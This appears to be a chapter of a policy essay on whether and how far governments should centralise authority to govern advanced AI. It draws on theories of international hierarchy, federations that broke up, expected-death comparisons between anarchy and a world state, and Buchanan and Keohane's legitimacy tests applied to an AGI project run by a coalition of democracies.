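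Lake measured American authority over other countries from 1950 to 2000 with four indicators, two for security and two for the economy:

- **Troops.** He divided the number of American soldiers in a country by its population.
- **Outside alliances.** He divided 1 by one more than the number of a country's allies that are not also allies of the United States. A country with no outside allies scores 1, and one with three scores 0.25. A country without an American alliance scores 0.
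- **Currency.** He ranked countries on four levels, from those whose currency floats freely to those that use the dollar or tie their money to it completely.
- **Trade.** He took a country's trade with the United States as a share of its GDP and subtracted its trade with the other permanent members of the Security Council. If the shares are 30% and 14%, the country scores 16%.

Lake then scaled each indicator so that the highest value in 1995 was 1. That year Panama was the country most subordinate to the United States on security, and Canada on the economy. Canada's position suggests that the economic scale partly measures something other than authority. Canada would trade heavily with its only large neighbour whether or not it accepted any American right to command, yet Lake treats a government's long failure to find other trading partners as tacit acceptance of American influence.

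*Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of online course notes, reanalyses the data behind Lake's finding that subordinate states spend less on defence. It confirms the finding for security ties but finds no significant effect for economic ones. Its estimate implies that a country as subordinate on security as Panama was in 1995 would spend about a 77% smaller share of its GDP on defence than a similar country outside American authority. Countries more subordinate on security also start fewer armed disputes, with the predicted chance of starting one in a given year falling from as much as 8% at the bottom of the security scale to below 1% at the top.

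Dominant states usually keep their side of the bargain. Lake found that they are significantly more likely to help a subordinate in a crisis than to help other countries. They don't promise to help every time, partly because a country certain of rescue might pick fights. Subordinates tend to follow their protector into war, often with few troops or none, as nearly all the Latin American countries did in the Second World War.

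This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Lake's results typically lose statistical significance once he allows for differences between regions. He attributes this to American authority itself clustering by region, but something else about those regions could explain why they are peaceful. Low defence spending in Panama after 1989 is also weak evidence of a bargain, because the United States invaded that year and destroyed Panama's army.

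Janice Bially Mattern and Ayşe Zarakol reviewed research on hierarchy in *Hierarchies in World Politics* (2016) and stressed how closely hierarchy is tied to power. In *Theorising Hierarchies*, Zarakol contrasts bargaining theories like Lake's with work, much of it feminist or post-colonial, that treats hierarchy as deep inequality that nobody designed and subordinates cannot easily renegotiate. On this view, a country's place in the order already shapes what it wants and can do, so it does not start out independent and then give up some of its freedom in a bargain. Zarakol notes that research on bargains had mostly overlooked how such inequalities influence them.

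Her point matters for judging an AI treaty. Suppose a government with no AI industry joins because the treaty's founders control all the chips and models it needs. Lake would ask whether the government receives enough order to justify the freedom it gives up. But it might have signed only because refusing would have been worse, so its signature is poor evidence that it considers the treaty rightful.

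### The European Union as a partial hierarchy

The European Union negotiates trade deals for all its members and can order a government to recover an illegal subsidy from a company. Most of its laws pass if 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population, vote for them, so a majority can overrule a government. But each government can block almost any decision on foreign policy and defence.

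The European Union enforces its laws without an army because national courts apply them. In 2021 its Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for defying a ruling about Polish judges, and the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. An AI authority could penalise members the same way if it paid them something valuable, such as a share of the profits from a joint project. The penalty would have little effect on a great power that paid in more than it received.

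A member can leave the European Union, as Britain did in 2020. The Union developed under American protection, and Lake added that it replaced American economic authority in western Europe as that authority faded in the 1970s. He left open whether the Europeans could form a common defence policy.

### Powers that restrain each other

Deudney argues that states can escape anarchy without creating a hierarchy, in which somebody is in charge, by arranging power so that each holder can check the others. He calls this "negarchy". Unlike rivals in an ordinary balance of power, who can arm as they like, states in a negarchy are restrained by institutions that they have all agreed to.

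His main example is the United States between the constitution of 1787 and the start of the Civil War in 1861. The federal government could collect taxes, regulate trade and make treaties, but it depended on the states for most of its soldiers. James Madison estimated in 1788 that a federal army could have at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, and that it would face state militias of nearly half a million. In 1794 President Washington used about 13,000 militiamen from four states to put down a tax revolt in Pennsylvania. But in the War of 1812 the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to hand over their militias for a war they opposed.

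This arrangement kept the peace between the American states for over seventy years, although they had the advantages of a common language and an ocean that protected them from most enemies. The constitution did not settle whether a state could leave, and the conflict over slavery led to a war over it.

Deudney wants to restrain nuclear weapons in a similar way. According to Jebari and Adler, he would demobilise the weapons, separate their parts, slow down their use and require several authorities to agree to any launch. Deterrence would survive, but no single government would control the weapons. A small precedent dates from around 1960, when a British and an American officer each had to turn a key before a crew in Britain could launch a Thor missile.

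Suppose three key-holders decide independently, and each would wrongly approve a launch in 10% of false alarms and approve a justified retaliation 90% of the time. If a launch needs all three to approve, only one false alarm in a thousand would lead to one. A justified retaliation would still go ahead 73% of the time, which is probably enough to deter most attackers. The benefit would be much smaller if all three relied on the same faulty radar.

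Jebari and Adler report that Deudney expects this to end anarchy, because even the strongest states would come to depend on the institution for their security. That seems right only if no state can secretly build weapons that need only one key, so his plan would also need inspectors.

*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* gives another reason why a world republic could remain small and liberal. Governments use foreign threats to justify heavy taxes, conscription and the suppression of dissent, and a world government would have no foreigners to fear. However, its rulers could point to rebels or a rogue AI instead.

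### A ladder with six rungs

These arrangements can form a ladder, on which each rung gives the common body a power that the one below lacks.

| Rung | What the body can do | Example | How members leave | AI problem it could solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Collect reports and host talks | The 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents | With notice | Governments learn too late about a dangerous system |
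| Inspection | Enter sites and report what it finds | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Three months' notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Each side would comply but suspects the other of cheating |
| Licensing | Forbid an activity until it gives permission | The International Seabed Authority | One year's notice | Companies or governments start reckless training runs |
| Joint project | Carry out the dangerous activity itself | Urenco, which enriches uranium for reactors | By leaving the partnership, perhaps with a plant | Members race each other to build the same system |
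| Limited federation | Give members binding orders on security and call on their forces | The United States, 1787–1861 | Disputed | A member refuses to shut down a forbidden project |
| World state | Use force against anyone on its own authority | None, though India is a national equivalent | No right to leave | Small groups anywhere can build dangerous AI |

The 1986 convention followed the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union did not admit for more than two days. The channel for reporting AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 involves the same level of centralisation as the convention.

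The Seabed Authority shows that a licensing body restrains only governments that accept it. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, nobody may mine the seabed beyond national waters without the Authority's approval. The United States never joined, and in April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up American permits for mining there.

Urenco grew out of a 1970 agreement between Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to enrich uranium together. Later in the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home and used them in Pakistan's bomb programme. A joint AI project would also have to guard against theft by its own staff. Each of the three countries now has a Urenco plant on its soil, so a government that left the partnership could seize the working plant there.

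An international body's exit rules matter as much as its powers. A state that can quit a licensing body on a year's notice accepts the body's authority only while that suits the state, so international anarchy continues. An inspection treaty would bind states more tightly than a joint project if they could leave the project but not the treaty.

Wendt would object that under any arrangement short of a world state, a great power could still go to war without permission. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* describes an alternative from the British scholar Anthony McGrew, who would gradually give existing bodies, such as the World Trade Organization and the Security Council, more formal powers. States could then centralise authority at different speeds on different issues. This would not answer Wendt's objection, because great powers are least willing to give up authority over war.

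### Finding the lowest rung that would hold

Suppose governments want to ban training runs above 10²⁷ calculations. In the worst case, a country breaks the ban openly by expelling the inspectors and starting a run with chips it already has. Suppose also that the other members need two months to agree on a response and carry it out.

Consultation would not be enough. In the earlier game, where a successful cheat dominates its rival, complying can be the better choice only if the chance of catching a cheat in time is more than one in three. With reports that nobody can check, the chance would be far lower.

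Inspection might be enough, depending on how many chips the violator has. At full speed, 100,000 H100s take about four months to complete a run of 10²⁷ calculations, so the others could respond before it finished. A million H100s take only 12 days. The two-month response is fast enough if no member can use more than about 190,000 H100s, or equivalent chips, in one run. With a one-month response, the limit would be about 390,000. The world already has around 20 million advanced AI chips, so the leading countries probably have well over either number.

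Licensing could close this gap if the chips stopped working unless several members kept renewing their licences. A violator with a million H100s would then have to break the locks before starting its 12-day run. If that took three months, the other members would have plenty of time to respond. If it took a week, the whole breakout would last 19 days and licensing would fail too. For this ban, licensing is the least centralised option that would work, provided that the locks take at least seven weeks to break.

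Governments would gain little here by centralising more authority. A joint project would not make the response any faster, and it would create a very capable system for spies to steal. It would make sense if members refused to go without the benefits of the forbidden systems. A federation could order its members to respond, which would help if they were likely to hesitate. But a great power that refuses to let others license its chips is even less likely to join a federation, so centralising further rarely helps when a government will not join.

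How much authority the common body needs depends on the rule it enforces. If the limit were 10²⁴, the main danger would be thousands of small sites, of perhaps a hundred chips each, in countries that cannot or will not police them. The body would then need the right to enter those countries without their permission, which would give it powers close to those of a limited federation.

### Signs that a rung is too low or too high

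Lake's work on defence spending found that countries that trust a protector spend less on protecting themselves, which suggests a test for an AI treaty. If members keep funding large secret projects, stockpile chips they have no licence to use, or seek side deals with countries outside the treaty, they do not believe the treaty protects them, and it centralises too little authority. The same is true if a member can refuse an inspection without penalty, or if inspectors prove a violation and no one acts before the violator finishes.

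An international body probably has too much authority if it starts to use its powers in unrelated disputes, blocks work that nobody considers dangerous, or drives out members that never broke the rules. Britain left the European Union because many of its voters thought the Union had too much authority over their laws and borders, not because of a single failed policy.

A power that the body never uses is harder to judge, because it may have deterred violations or been unnecessary. Members could test this by suspending the power for a low-risk category of training runs and seeing whether violations increased. The test would be safe only if inspectors could detect a violation in time to stop it.

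Governments may not be able to undo the mistake of centralising too little authority or too much. A single failure of a ban on superintelligence might be irreversible, and a body with too much power might refuse to give it back. Governments could start with limited central authority and agree in advance what would lead them to increase it, such as the discovery of a hidden data centre above a certain size. If they also drafted the next treaty in advance, they would not have to negotiate it during a crisis.

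### The case for staying in anarchy

Some people would centralise as little authority as possible. Sovereign states can share rules and solve large problems without a ruler. In 1958, during the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox. The organisation could not compel any government to take part, but both superpowers supported the campaign, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Lake himself found one exception to the link between dominant powers and regional peace. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations built its security cooperation almost entirely outside American authority, though a financial crisis and new disputes set that cooperation back in the late 1990s.

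The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued in 1949 that people obey governments mainly because they already belong to a community that accepts the laws as just, and that no treaty can create such a community. This is a serious objection to a world state and probably to a federation. It matters much less for a body that licenses chips, because it needs the cooperation of a few governments and companies, not the loyalty of billions of people.

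Defenders of a world of many states also value variety. John Stuart Mill credited Europe's progress to the diversity of its nations. Columbus could go to Castile when the king of Portugal turned him down, whereas in China nobody could send out the great fleets once the Ming court had ended their voyages in the 1430s. Applied to AI, the argument is that since nobody yet knows how to make very advanced systems safe, one authority might approve a flawed method for the whole world. Every system would then share the flaw, and countries that tried different methods would be more likely to discover it.

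The strength of this argument depends on whether mistakes stay local. Other countries can watch one country's bad policy on AI in schools and avoid it, but if a country loses control of a superintelligence, there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake. Variety is therefore a good reason to keep an AI authority out of most uses of AI, but a weak reason to let every country train whatever it likes.

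Deudney thinks states may well choose to stay in anarchy, and that this will sooner or later lead to a nuclear war. His opponents can reply that every level of central authority beyond inspection brings its own dangers, and that states can still centralise further if anarchy gets worse. That reply is weaker for AI, because a country that has gained a decisive lead would have little reason to accept more central authority.

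Someone who wants the world to keep many sovereign states could still accept an international body that licenses very large AI training runs. Governments that guard their independence already follow international rules on radio frequencies. The stakes are lower with radio, because no country could conquer the others by breaking those rules.

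## Weighing the risk that war becomes civil war

Deudney's prediction of a nuclear war is a reason to want a world government only if wars under that government would be fewer or smaller. Critics doubt they would be, arguing that people would still fight over land, religion and power without national borders, and that these wars would just be called civil wars.

### What Waltz and Kant feared

The realist political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known version of this objection in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States will hand power to a central body only if it can protect them. The stronger the members are, and the more they fear each other, the more power that body needs. But the more power it has, the more each member gains by controlling it, or loses if a rival does. Waltz also doubted that a new world government could raise enough money and troops to hold such a divided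 society together. Because states would have reason to fight over a government too weak to stop them, he argued, the mere prospect of one would lead them to prepare for a world civil war.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. He expected the result to be a "soulless despotism" that crushes people's better impulses and "will finally lapse into anarchy".

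Kant aimed this objection at a "universal monarchy", in which one power absorbs the rest. He thought a world republic was the right ideal, though out of reach in his time. His objection therefore counts more against a world government imposed by one dominant power than against one formed by consent. Waltz's applies more to the second kind, because a conqueror has already won the fight to control the central government. Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that a universal monarch would keep the peace because he would own everything and want nothing more. Waltz's objection also answers this argument, because other people could still want to be the monarch.

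The objection combines three claims that each need their own evidence: that civil wars would replace wars between states, that they would be as deadly, and that only a tyranny could prevent them.

### Would civil wars replace wars between states?

Most wars are already civil wars. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP, 2026) counted 65 armed conflicts involving at least one government in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Only eight were between states, although that was also a record and four times the 2023 number. A world government that ended all eight and changed nothing else would still face 57 conflicts.

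Civil wars have also killed more people in recent decades. Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024) uses the same program's figures, which now run to 2025:

| Type of violence, 1989–2025 | Deaths | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| A government against an armed group | 2.1 million | About half |
| Governments or armed groups killing civilians | 1.3 million | About three in ten |
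| State against state | 510,000 | One in eight |
| Armed groups against each other | 400,000 | One in ten |

These figures leave out deaths from hunger and disease, which can far outnumber deaths from fighting. By this count, if no state had fought another since 1989, the total would have been only about an eighth lower. The 800,000 deaths in Rwanda, most of them in the genocide of 1994, outnumber those in all the wars between states. Wendt's minimal world state, with authority only over war between its members, might not have prevented the deaths in Rwanda. A stronger one could have sent troops, whereas the UN Security Council voted in April 1994 to cut its peacekeeping force there to 270 people.

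Wars inside today's states are a poor guide to wars inside a world state, partly because many of today's rebels have foreign help. In Mozambique, the rebel movement Renamo depended first on white-ruled Rhodesia and then on South Africa, and it made peace in 1992 after that support had faded. Rebels against a world government would have no foreign sponsor and no border to retreat across, so civil wars might be rarer and shorter. But the losing side could not go into exile either, which would give it more reason to keep fighting.

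The rebels could also be much stronger than those in most current civil wars, which are in poor countries whose governments are fighting fairly small groups. A world state would include regions that had recently been great powers, with arms factories, trained officers and a long habit of governing themselves. A war between two of these regions would look much more like a world war than like the fighting in Myanmar.

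Rebellions also cluster within countries. Rustad (2026) notes in *Conflict Trends* that the 65 conflicts took place in only 35 countries, of which just 16 had a single conflict. Myanmar had five civil conflicts at once. One likely reason is that a government whose army is fighting in one region is easier to defy in another. A world government at war on one continent would have the same problem on the others.

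### Federations that broke up

Federations are closer to a world state than most countries are, because their members often have governments, and sometimes forces, of their own. Some well-known cases show how differently their crises have ended:

| Federation | What happened | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Seven Catholic cantons formed a league and lost a short war in 1847 | 100 |
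| United States | Eleven states left in 1860–61 and lost the war that followed | 750,000 |
| West Indies Federation | Dissolved in 1962 after Jamaica voted to leave | None |
| Nigeria | Biafra declared independence in 1967 and surrendered in 1970 | 1 million or more, mostly from hunger |
| Pakistan | The eastern half became Bangladesh in 1971 | Between 300,000 and 3 million |
| Yugoslavia | Broke up from 1991 | 130,000 or more |
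| Czechoslovakia | Divided by agreement in 1993 | None |

This is not a random sample, so it cannot show how often federations fail. But it suggests that federations can break up without bloodshed when the central government lets members leave. A world state could not safely allow this, because a member that left could rearm. Wendt's ban on leaving would therefore rule out the way Czechoslovakia avoided a war.

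Even a peaceful break-up may only postpone the fighting. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 with little violence for its size. Russia and Ukraine are now fighting the deadliest war in the world, and the Uppsala program classifies it as a war between states only because the union no longer exists.

### The American Civil War

The United States fits Waltz's argument better than any other case. By 1860 the federal government was powerful enough that it mattered greatly who controlled it, above all for whether slavery could spread into new territories. Abraham Lincoln won that year's presidential election with about 40% of the vote, although his name was not on the ballot in most of the South. Seven southern states, which had lost control of the federal government and did not expect to regain it, left the Union before he took office.

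The federal government was also weak. Its army had about 16,000 soldiers, and roughly a quarter of its officers joined the South. Madison had expected the state militias to protect the states from federal tyranny, but they also gave the rebels the beginnings of an army. When Lincoln called for 75,000 militiamen in April 1861 to put down the rebellion, four more states seceded rather than help him, which enlarged the war. A world government that ordered its members to fight another member could get the same response.

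The American Civil War killed about 750,000 people, or 2.4% of the US population, according to a modern estimate based on census records. The same share of today's 8.2 billion people would be almost 200 million.

Whether this counts against federation depends on the period we compare. From 1815 to 1914, wars between the sovereign states of Europe probably killed well under 1% of Europeans, so the American federation did worse than European anarchy. The two world wars then killed tens of millions of Europeans, while the American states remained at peace with each other. A critic making the comparison in 1914 would have drawn the wrong lesson, though nobody can be sure that a comparison made in 2026 is more reliable.

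### Would civil wars be as deadly?

Wars between states are rare, but a few are enormous. Uppsala University recorded at least 94,700 deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2025, about 62% of all battle-related deaths that year. The other 64 conflicts therefore averaged about 900 deaths each.

The gap would be far larger in a period that included a great-power war. The Second World War killed more than 50 million people, about twelve times the Uppsala program's entire count since 1989, although the larger figure includes deaths from hunger and disease. Great powers have not fought a war with each other since 1989, so averages from this period are of little use in judging the danger that most worries advocates of a world state.

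But the worst civil wars come close to the world wars in the share of the world's population they kill. The Taiping Rebellion in China, from 1850 to 1864, killed at least 20 million people, mostly through hunger and disease. That was about 1.7% of the people then alive, compared with between 2% and 3% in the Second World War. Waltz himself pointed out that the deadliest wars of the century after Napoleon took place within states.

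Supporters of a world state can reply that these examples leave out nuclear weapons. If member states had given them up, a civil war might kill millions but could not destroy civilisation within hours. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* makes a related point against Kant, who could treat continued anarchy as the safer choice because no war in his time could kill everybody.

This reply is sound but limited, and Wendt would find it harder to use because his world state lets members keep their armies. Disarmed countries would still know how to make a nuclear bomb. The American strategist Thomas Schelling argued in 1962 that a war in a disarmed world would begin as a race to rearm. The Manhattan Project took about three years to produce the first bomb, less than the four years the American Civil War lasted. A modern region with reactors, uranium and the relevant engineers would need much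 less time, so the central authority would have to win quickly or seize the nuclear sites at the start.

The central authority might also keep some nuclear weapons of its own to deter rebels, which would make control of it even more worth fighting for. The Soviet collapse offers only limited reassurance. In 1991 Soviet strategic nuclear weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and by 1996 all the warheads had been moved to Russia without anyone using one. But the other three countries were not at war with Russia at the time, as rebels would be with the central authority.

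### Does preventing civil war require a tyrant?

Wendt would say that governments prevent civil war mainly by being legitimate, and the evidence partly supports him. *Political violence in democracies* (2025) calls it well established that democracies have less political violence than autocracies. If tyranny were the only way to keep the peace, we would expect autocracies to have less.

But peace may also help cause democracy, since elections are easier to hold in rich and stable countries. The same article finds that scholars know surprisingly little about why some democracies are much more violent than others. A world democracy would begin with billions of voters who had never shared a government, so the record of Denmark or New Zealand does not help much in predicting what would happen to it.

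Legitimacy can also be strong in most places and absent in one. In 1861 most northerners thought Lincoln's government entirely legitimate, and most white southerners did not. A world government supported by 80% of humanity could still face a civil war if the other 20% lived in one region, had an army and expected to lose every vote that mattered to them.

India is probably the most useful comparison. It has over 1.4 billion people and 22 officially listed languages, and it has remained a democracy except for 21 months of emergency rule in the 1970s. It has also fought insurgencies for decades, and those in Punjab and Kashmir killed tens of thousands of people. In areas that the government declares "disturbed", a special law lets soldiers arrest people without a warrant and shoot to kill in some circumstances. India has held together without becoming a tyranny, though many Kashmiris would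 say they have lived under one.

The defeated American South shows another way that keeping the peace can do harm. Federal troops stayed there until 1877 and for a time protected the rights of former slaves. After the troops left, white southerners accepted the Union, and southern states stripped most black citizens of the vote. The federal government avoided a second civil war without becoming a dictatorship, but partly by letting local majorities tyrannise others. A world government that wanted to keep its most restless members might be tempted to do the same.

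### Comparing expected deaths

All three claims are therefore partly true, and someone choosing between anarchy and a world state has to weigh them. One way is to compare expected deaths, the chance of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Every figure here is illustrative.

Suppose that under anarchy there is a 20% chance each century of a war that kills 500 million people. That is 100 million expected deaths. Suppose a world state has a 50% chance each century of a civil war that kills 100 million, or 50 million expected deaths. These assumptions are generous to Waltz's view, since they make a large civil war two and a half times as likely as the war it replaces. The world state still has fewer expected deaths overall, but only if tyranny causes fewer than 50 million a century.

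The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Change to the starting figures | Deaths expected from war between states | Deaths expected from world civil war | Room left for tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Deterrence works better, so the chance of war between states is 5% | 25 million | 50 million | None: the world state is worse by 25 million |
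| War between states kills 2 billion | 400 million | 50 million | 350 million |
| Members stay disarmed, so a civil war kills 20 million | 100 million | 10 million | 90 million |
| A civil war kills the same share as the American one, about 200 million | 100 million | 100 million | None |
| Rebels rebuild nuclear weapons, so a civil war kills 500 million | 100 million | 250 million | None: the world state is worse by 150 million |

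With the starting probabilities, a world state can come out ahead only if its civil wars are less than 40% as deadly as the wars they replace (20% ÷ 50%). Whether its members can rearm during a civil war therefore matters at least as much as how often they rebel. The 2 billion deaths in the third row are plausible, because some climate scientists think famine after a large nuclear war could kill billions.

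Past tyrannies give a rough idea of what a bad world government could do. The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward killed about 30 million of China's 650 million people, or 4.6%, without a civil war. The same share of the world today would be about 380 million. If a world government had more than about a 13% chance each century of causing a disaster on that scale (50 ÷ 380), anarchy would be better on the starting figures. A lasting tyranny could cause more such disasters in later centuries, and deaths are only part of the harm it would do.

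The comparison also leaves out the danger of founding a world state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rousseau accepted that a federation of Europe would benefit everyone but thought that only a revolution could create one. He suspected that the federation might do more harm at once than it would prevent for ages. If founding a world state brought a 10% chance of a war that killed 500 million people, that would be 50 million expected deaths. After counting 25 million expected deaths a century from tyranny, the world state would save 25 million lives a century, so it would need two centuries to make up for its founding.

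The risk of extinction could outweigh all of this. Each 1% chance that a war kills everybody adds 82 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. This risk favours a world state if it comes only from wars between rival governments, but it makes no difference to the choice if a world civil war would be just as likely to kill everybody.

### What AI changes

AI could make civil war less likely by helping a central authority notice secret rearmament. With the figures above, if surveillance cut the chance of a world civil war from 50% to 10%, expected deaths would fall by 40 million a century. But the same cameras and software would help a tyrant. If they raised the chance of a disaster like Mao's famine by more than about 10 percentage points (40 ÷ 380), people would be safer without them.

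Surveillance helps a government only if it is able and willing to act on what it sees, so better information might not have prevented the American Civil War. The southern states announced their plans openly, and the outgoing president, James Buchanan, said that they had no right to leave and that he had no power to stop them.

Autonomous forces would deal with another of the Union's weaknesses, its officers' loyalty to their home states. Robert E. Lee turned down a senior command in the Union army because he would not fight against Virginia. Drones have no such loyalties, so an automated army would be less likely to divide along regional lines. But whoever captured its command system would gain the whole army at once, which would increase the incentive to fight for control of the centre, as Waltz feared. That struggle might take the form of a coup, which would probably kill fewer people than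 a civil war but be more likely to end in tyranny.

Rebels would have AI too. In Myanmar, groups fighting the military government have used commercial drones and 3D-printed guns against a much better-equipped army. Better software could make such weapons more accurate and easier to build, so that a region could sustain a long war without an arms industry. That would weaken the argument that disarmed members can fight only small wars.

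A pandemic virus designed with the help of AI would be far worse. If it raised the deaths from a world civil war from 100 million to 500 million, the world state would do worse than anarchy even without any tyranny, as in the last row of the table. But governments and terrorists could also use such a virus under anarchy, so it would raise the expected deaths under both systems. A world state would then have the advantage only if it were better at finding the laboratories that make such viruses. It could send investigators to any region not already in revolt without asking a foreign government for permission.

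## Testing whether a global authority is legitimate

A world government that can send investigators anywhere without permission might find a dangerous laboratory in time. That is a reason to want such a government, but it doesn't show that the government has a right to enter. Legitimacy in the normative sense means a right to rule, while in the sociological sense it means only a widespread belief in that right.

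Sociological and normative legitimacy need separate tests, because an authority can pass one and fail the other. A ruler who used AI to control what people read might convince them that he had a right to rule when he didn't, while a fair and useful agency might be hated because of false rumours. The sociological test helps to predict whether an authority will last, since Wendt thought stable rule needs recognition. The normative test helps to decide whether anyone ought to support it.

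### What a right to rule involves

The best-known normative test for international bodies comes from *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane. It covers bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council. In their account, a right to rule has two parts. The officials must be morally justified in making rules and penalizing people who break them. The people subject to the rules must also have a moral reason to follow them, or at least not to obstruct them, regardless of whether each rule is good. Someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has such a reason, even for rules they think pointless.

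Suppose an international agency limits the size of AI training runs, and one government thinks the limit is slightly too low. If the agency is legitimate, that government still has a reason to comply. If it isn't, the government's only reasons to comply are self-interest and fear, and either can disappear when circumstances change.

Buchanan and Keohane deliberately make their standard for legitimacy less demanding than justice. People disagree about what global justice requires, so if only a perfectly just institution deserved support, none would get enough support to work. They add that progress towards justice needs effective institutions, so withholding support from every unjust institution would be self-defeating.

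### The standard as a procedure

Their standard can be applied as five questions:

| Test | What to ask | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing consent | Do democracies that respect their citizens' rights still agree to it? | Members agreed once and have had no chance to reconsider |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Does it avoid persistent violations of the least disputed human rights (physical security, liberty, subsistence)? | Its sanctions keep people from getting enough food |
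| Comparative benefit | Does it provide something that people couldn't otherwise get? | A much better alternative is feasible, and it resists change |
| Institutional integrity | Does its conduct match its own goals and procedures? | Officials routinely ignore the rules they announced |
| Transparency | Can outsiders check all this, and challenge whom the body answers to? | It keeps refusing to release the information |

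The consent test is only a presumption, so a body set up to prevent unjust wars would not lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging one objected. The three middle tests are matters of degree, and the more of them a body passes, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane would excuse a failure if no workable alternative existed, the situation without the body were bad enough, and the body had the will and the means to improve.

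Their example of a failure of integrity is the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food while it was under sanctions in the 1990s. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates, and UN bodies did not follow their own oversight procedures.

Transparency matters so much because outsiders can rarely see whether a body passes the other tests, but they can see whether it answers questions. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to buying a used car, where the buyer can reasonably assume something is wrong if the seller won't let a mechanic look at it.

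Accountability alone doesn't make a global authority legitimate. The World Bank, for example, has long been highly accountable, but mostly to its largest donors rather than to the people its loans affect most. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want campaign groups, researchers and other outsiders to be able to dispute who officials answer to and what for, while national legislatures impose the penalties.

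They designed their standard for bodies that don't try to monopolise force, and Keohane later adapted it to places that lack both a strong government and a democratic public. A world state would hold far more power than the WTO, so it should have to meet a stricter test. Failing these five questions is therefore strong evidence that a proposed world government would be illegitimate, but passing them isn't enough to give it a right to use force.

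### Why not state consent?

By a simpler standard, an international body is legitimate if states created it by the recognised procedures of international law. This is easy to check, and defenders of the standard can add that it protects weak countries, since nobody can bind them without their agreement.

Buchanan and Keohane reply that many governments are undemocratic and abuse their citizens, so they have no legitimacy to pass on to global institutions. They argue that requiring every state's consent as a practical safeguard would give tyrannies a veto over the legitimacy of institutions the rest of the world needs. They also think weak states have more to fear from powerful states when those states act outside institutions than when they act within them.

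The consent of democracies counts for more, but Buchanan and Keohane don't think it is sufficient either. A small democracy can hardly stay out of the WTO, so its agreement isn't fully voluntary. Officials in a global body are also many steps removed from voters. And democratic governments answer to their own citizens, who may not care what happens to foreigners.

Defenders of state consent can fairly reply that somebody has to decide which governments count. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, rated India only "partly free" in 2021. Counting only "free" countries would therefore exclude the agreement of 1.4 billion Indians. A coalition that set the threshold itself could disqualify its critics. Agreeing in advance to use an outside rating would reduce this danger, though the choice of agency and threshold would still be political.

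The two standards can be combined for an AI treaty. In practice, the treaty needs China's consent, because otherwise it would not restrain one of the two leading powers. On Buchanan and Keohane's view, that consent adds nothing to the treaty's right to rule, which depends more on whether countries such as Japan, Brazil and Germany continue to agree.

### Why not global democracy?

The political theorists David Held and Daniele Archibugi set a much higher standard, which they call cosmopolitan democracy. Held argued that decisions affecting people's lives have moved to the global level, so people need democratic control there to govern themselves. A world parliament could provide this, while national and local governments would keep the decisions they could handle themselves. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* reports Held's worry that the lack of democracy in bodies like the Security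 Council could get much worse as they gain power.

Buchanan and Keohane agree with the values behind global democracy but think the conditions for it are missing. No worldwide public regularly debates common problems, and there is no agreement that a global government is needed. A federation of existing states would include many that aren't legitimate themselves. Elections also wouldn't be enough without a free press, an active civil society and checks on officials.

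That is a convincing reason not to demand a world parliament before supporting the WTO, but it is less convincing for a body that controls superintelligence, because such a body could decide much more than trade rules. In 2022 the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argued that global AI governance needs at least a democratic minimum to be legitimate, and that judging it only by its results ignores how it makes decisions. They concluded that much existing AI governance falls short.

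The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that full demands of justice arise only among people who live under a common sovereign that makes law in their name. On his view, treaty bodies don't have to meet those demands because they are bargains between governments, but a world state would. He also thought that global justice would most likely come about through unjust and illegitimate concentrations of power, which people could later contest and reform, as they had done with monarchies.

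Applied to AI, Nagel's view might excuse a badly flawed coalition as a first step. But his path to legitimate institutions depends on people being able to challenge the powerful afterwards. If AI let the first rulers lock in their position, nobody could make the later reforms. An illegitimate beginning is easier to defend if several parties can still stop the project.

### A coalition of democracies running AGI

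Forethought's Intelsat-style plan, in which nine democracies build AGI together and the United States holds most of the votes, does fairly well on consent because the founders are democracies and the agreement is temporary, so they would have to consent again. They could also act on second thoughts, since the leaders of every founding country would be able to use kill switches in the data centres. If technically possible, the model weights would be encrypted and divided up so that nobody could use them without the cooperation of two thirds of the founders.

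The consent of democracies outside the project is harder to get. They would be free to refuse, but a country that kept training its own frontier models would lose AI-related trade. Buchanan and Keohane found the same problem in the WTO, and it would be worse here if AI became the basis of most economies.

On human rights, the plan's promise to respect the sovereignty of countries that stop such training counts in its favour. The trade ban on countries that refuse is a bigger concern. Losing access to chatbots violates nobody's basic rights, but if AI produced most of the world's medicines and fertiliser, the ban could threaten the subsistence of people, most of whom would have had no part in their government's decision. Exempting food and medicine would remove much of this problem.

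Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit counts only feasible alternatives. Forethought itself says that a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate than the coalition, but less feasible and more vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council. If Forethought is right, the coalition passes the test. The founders would lose power in a UN project, so the judgement would be more reliable if somebody else made it.

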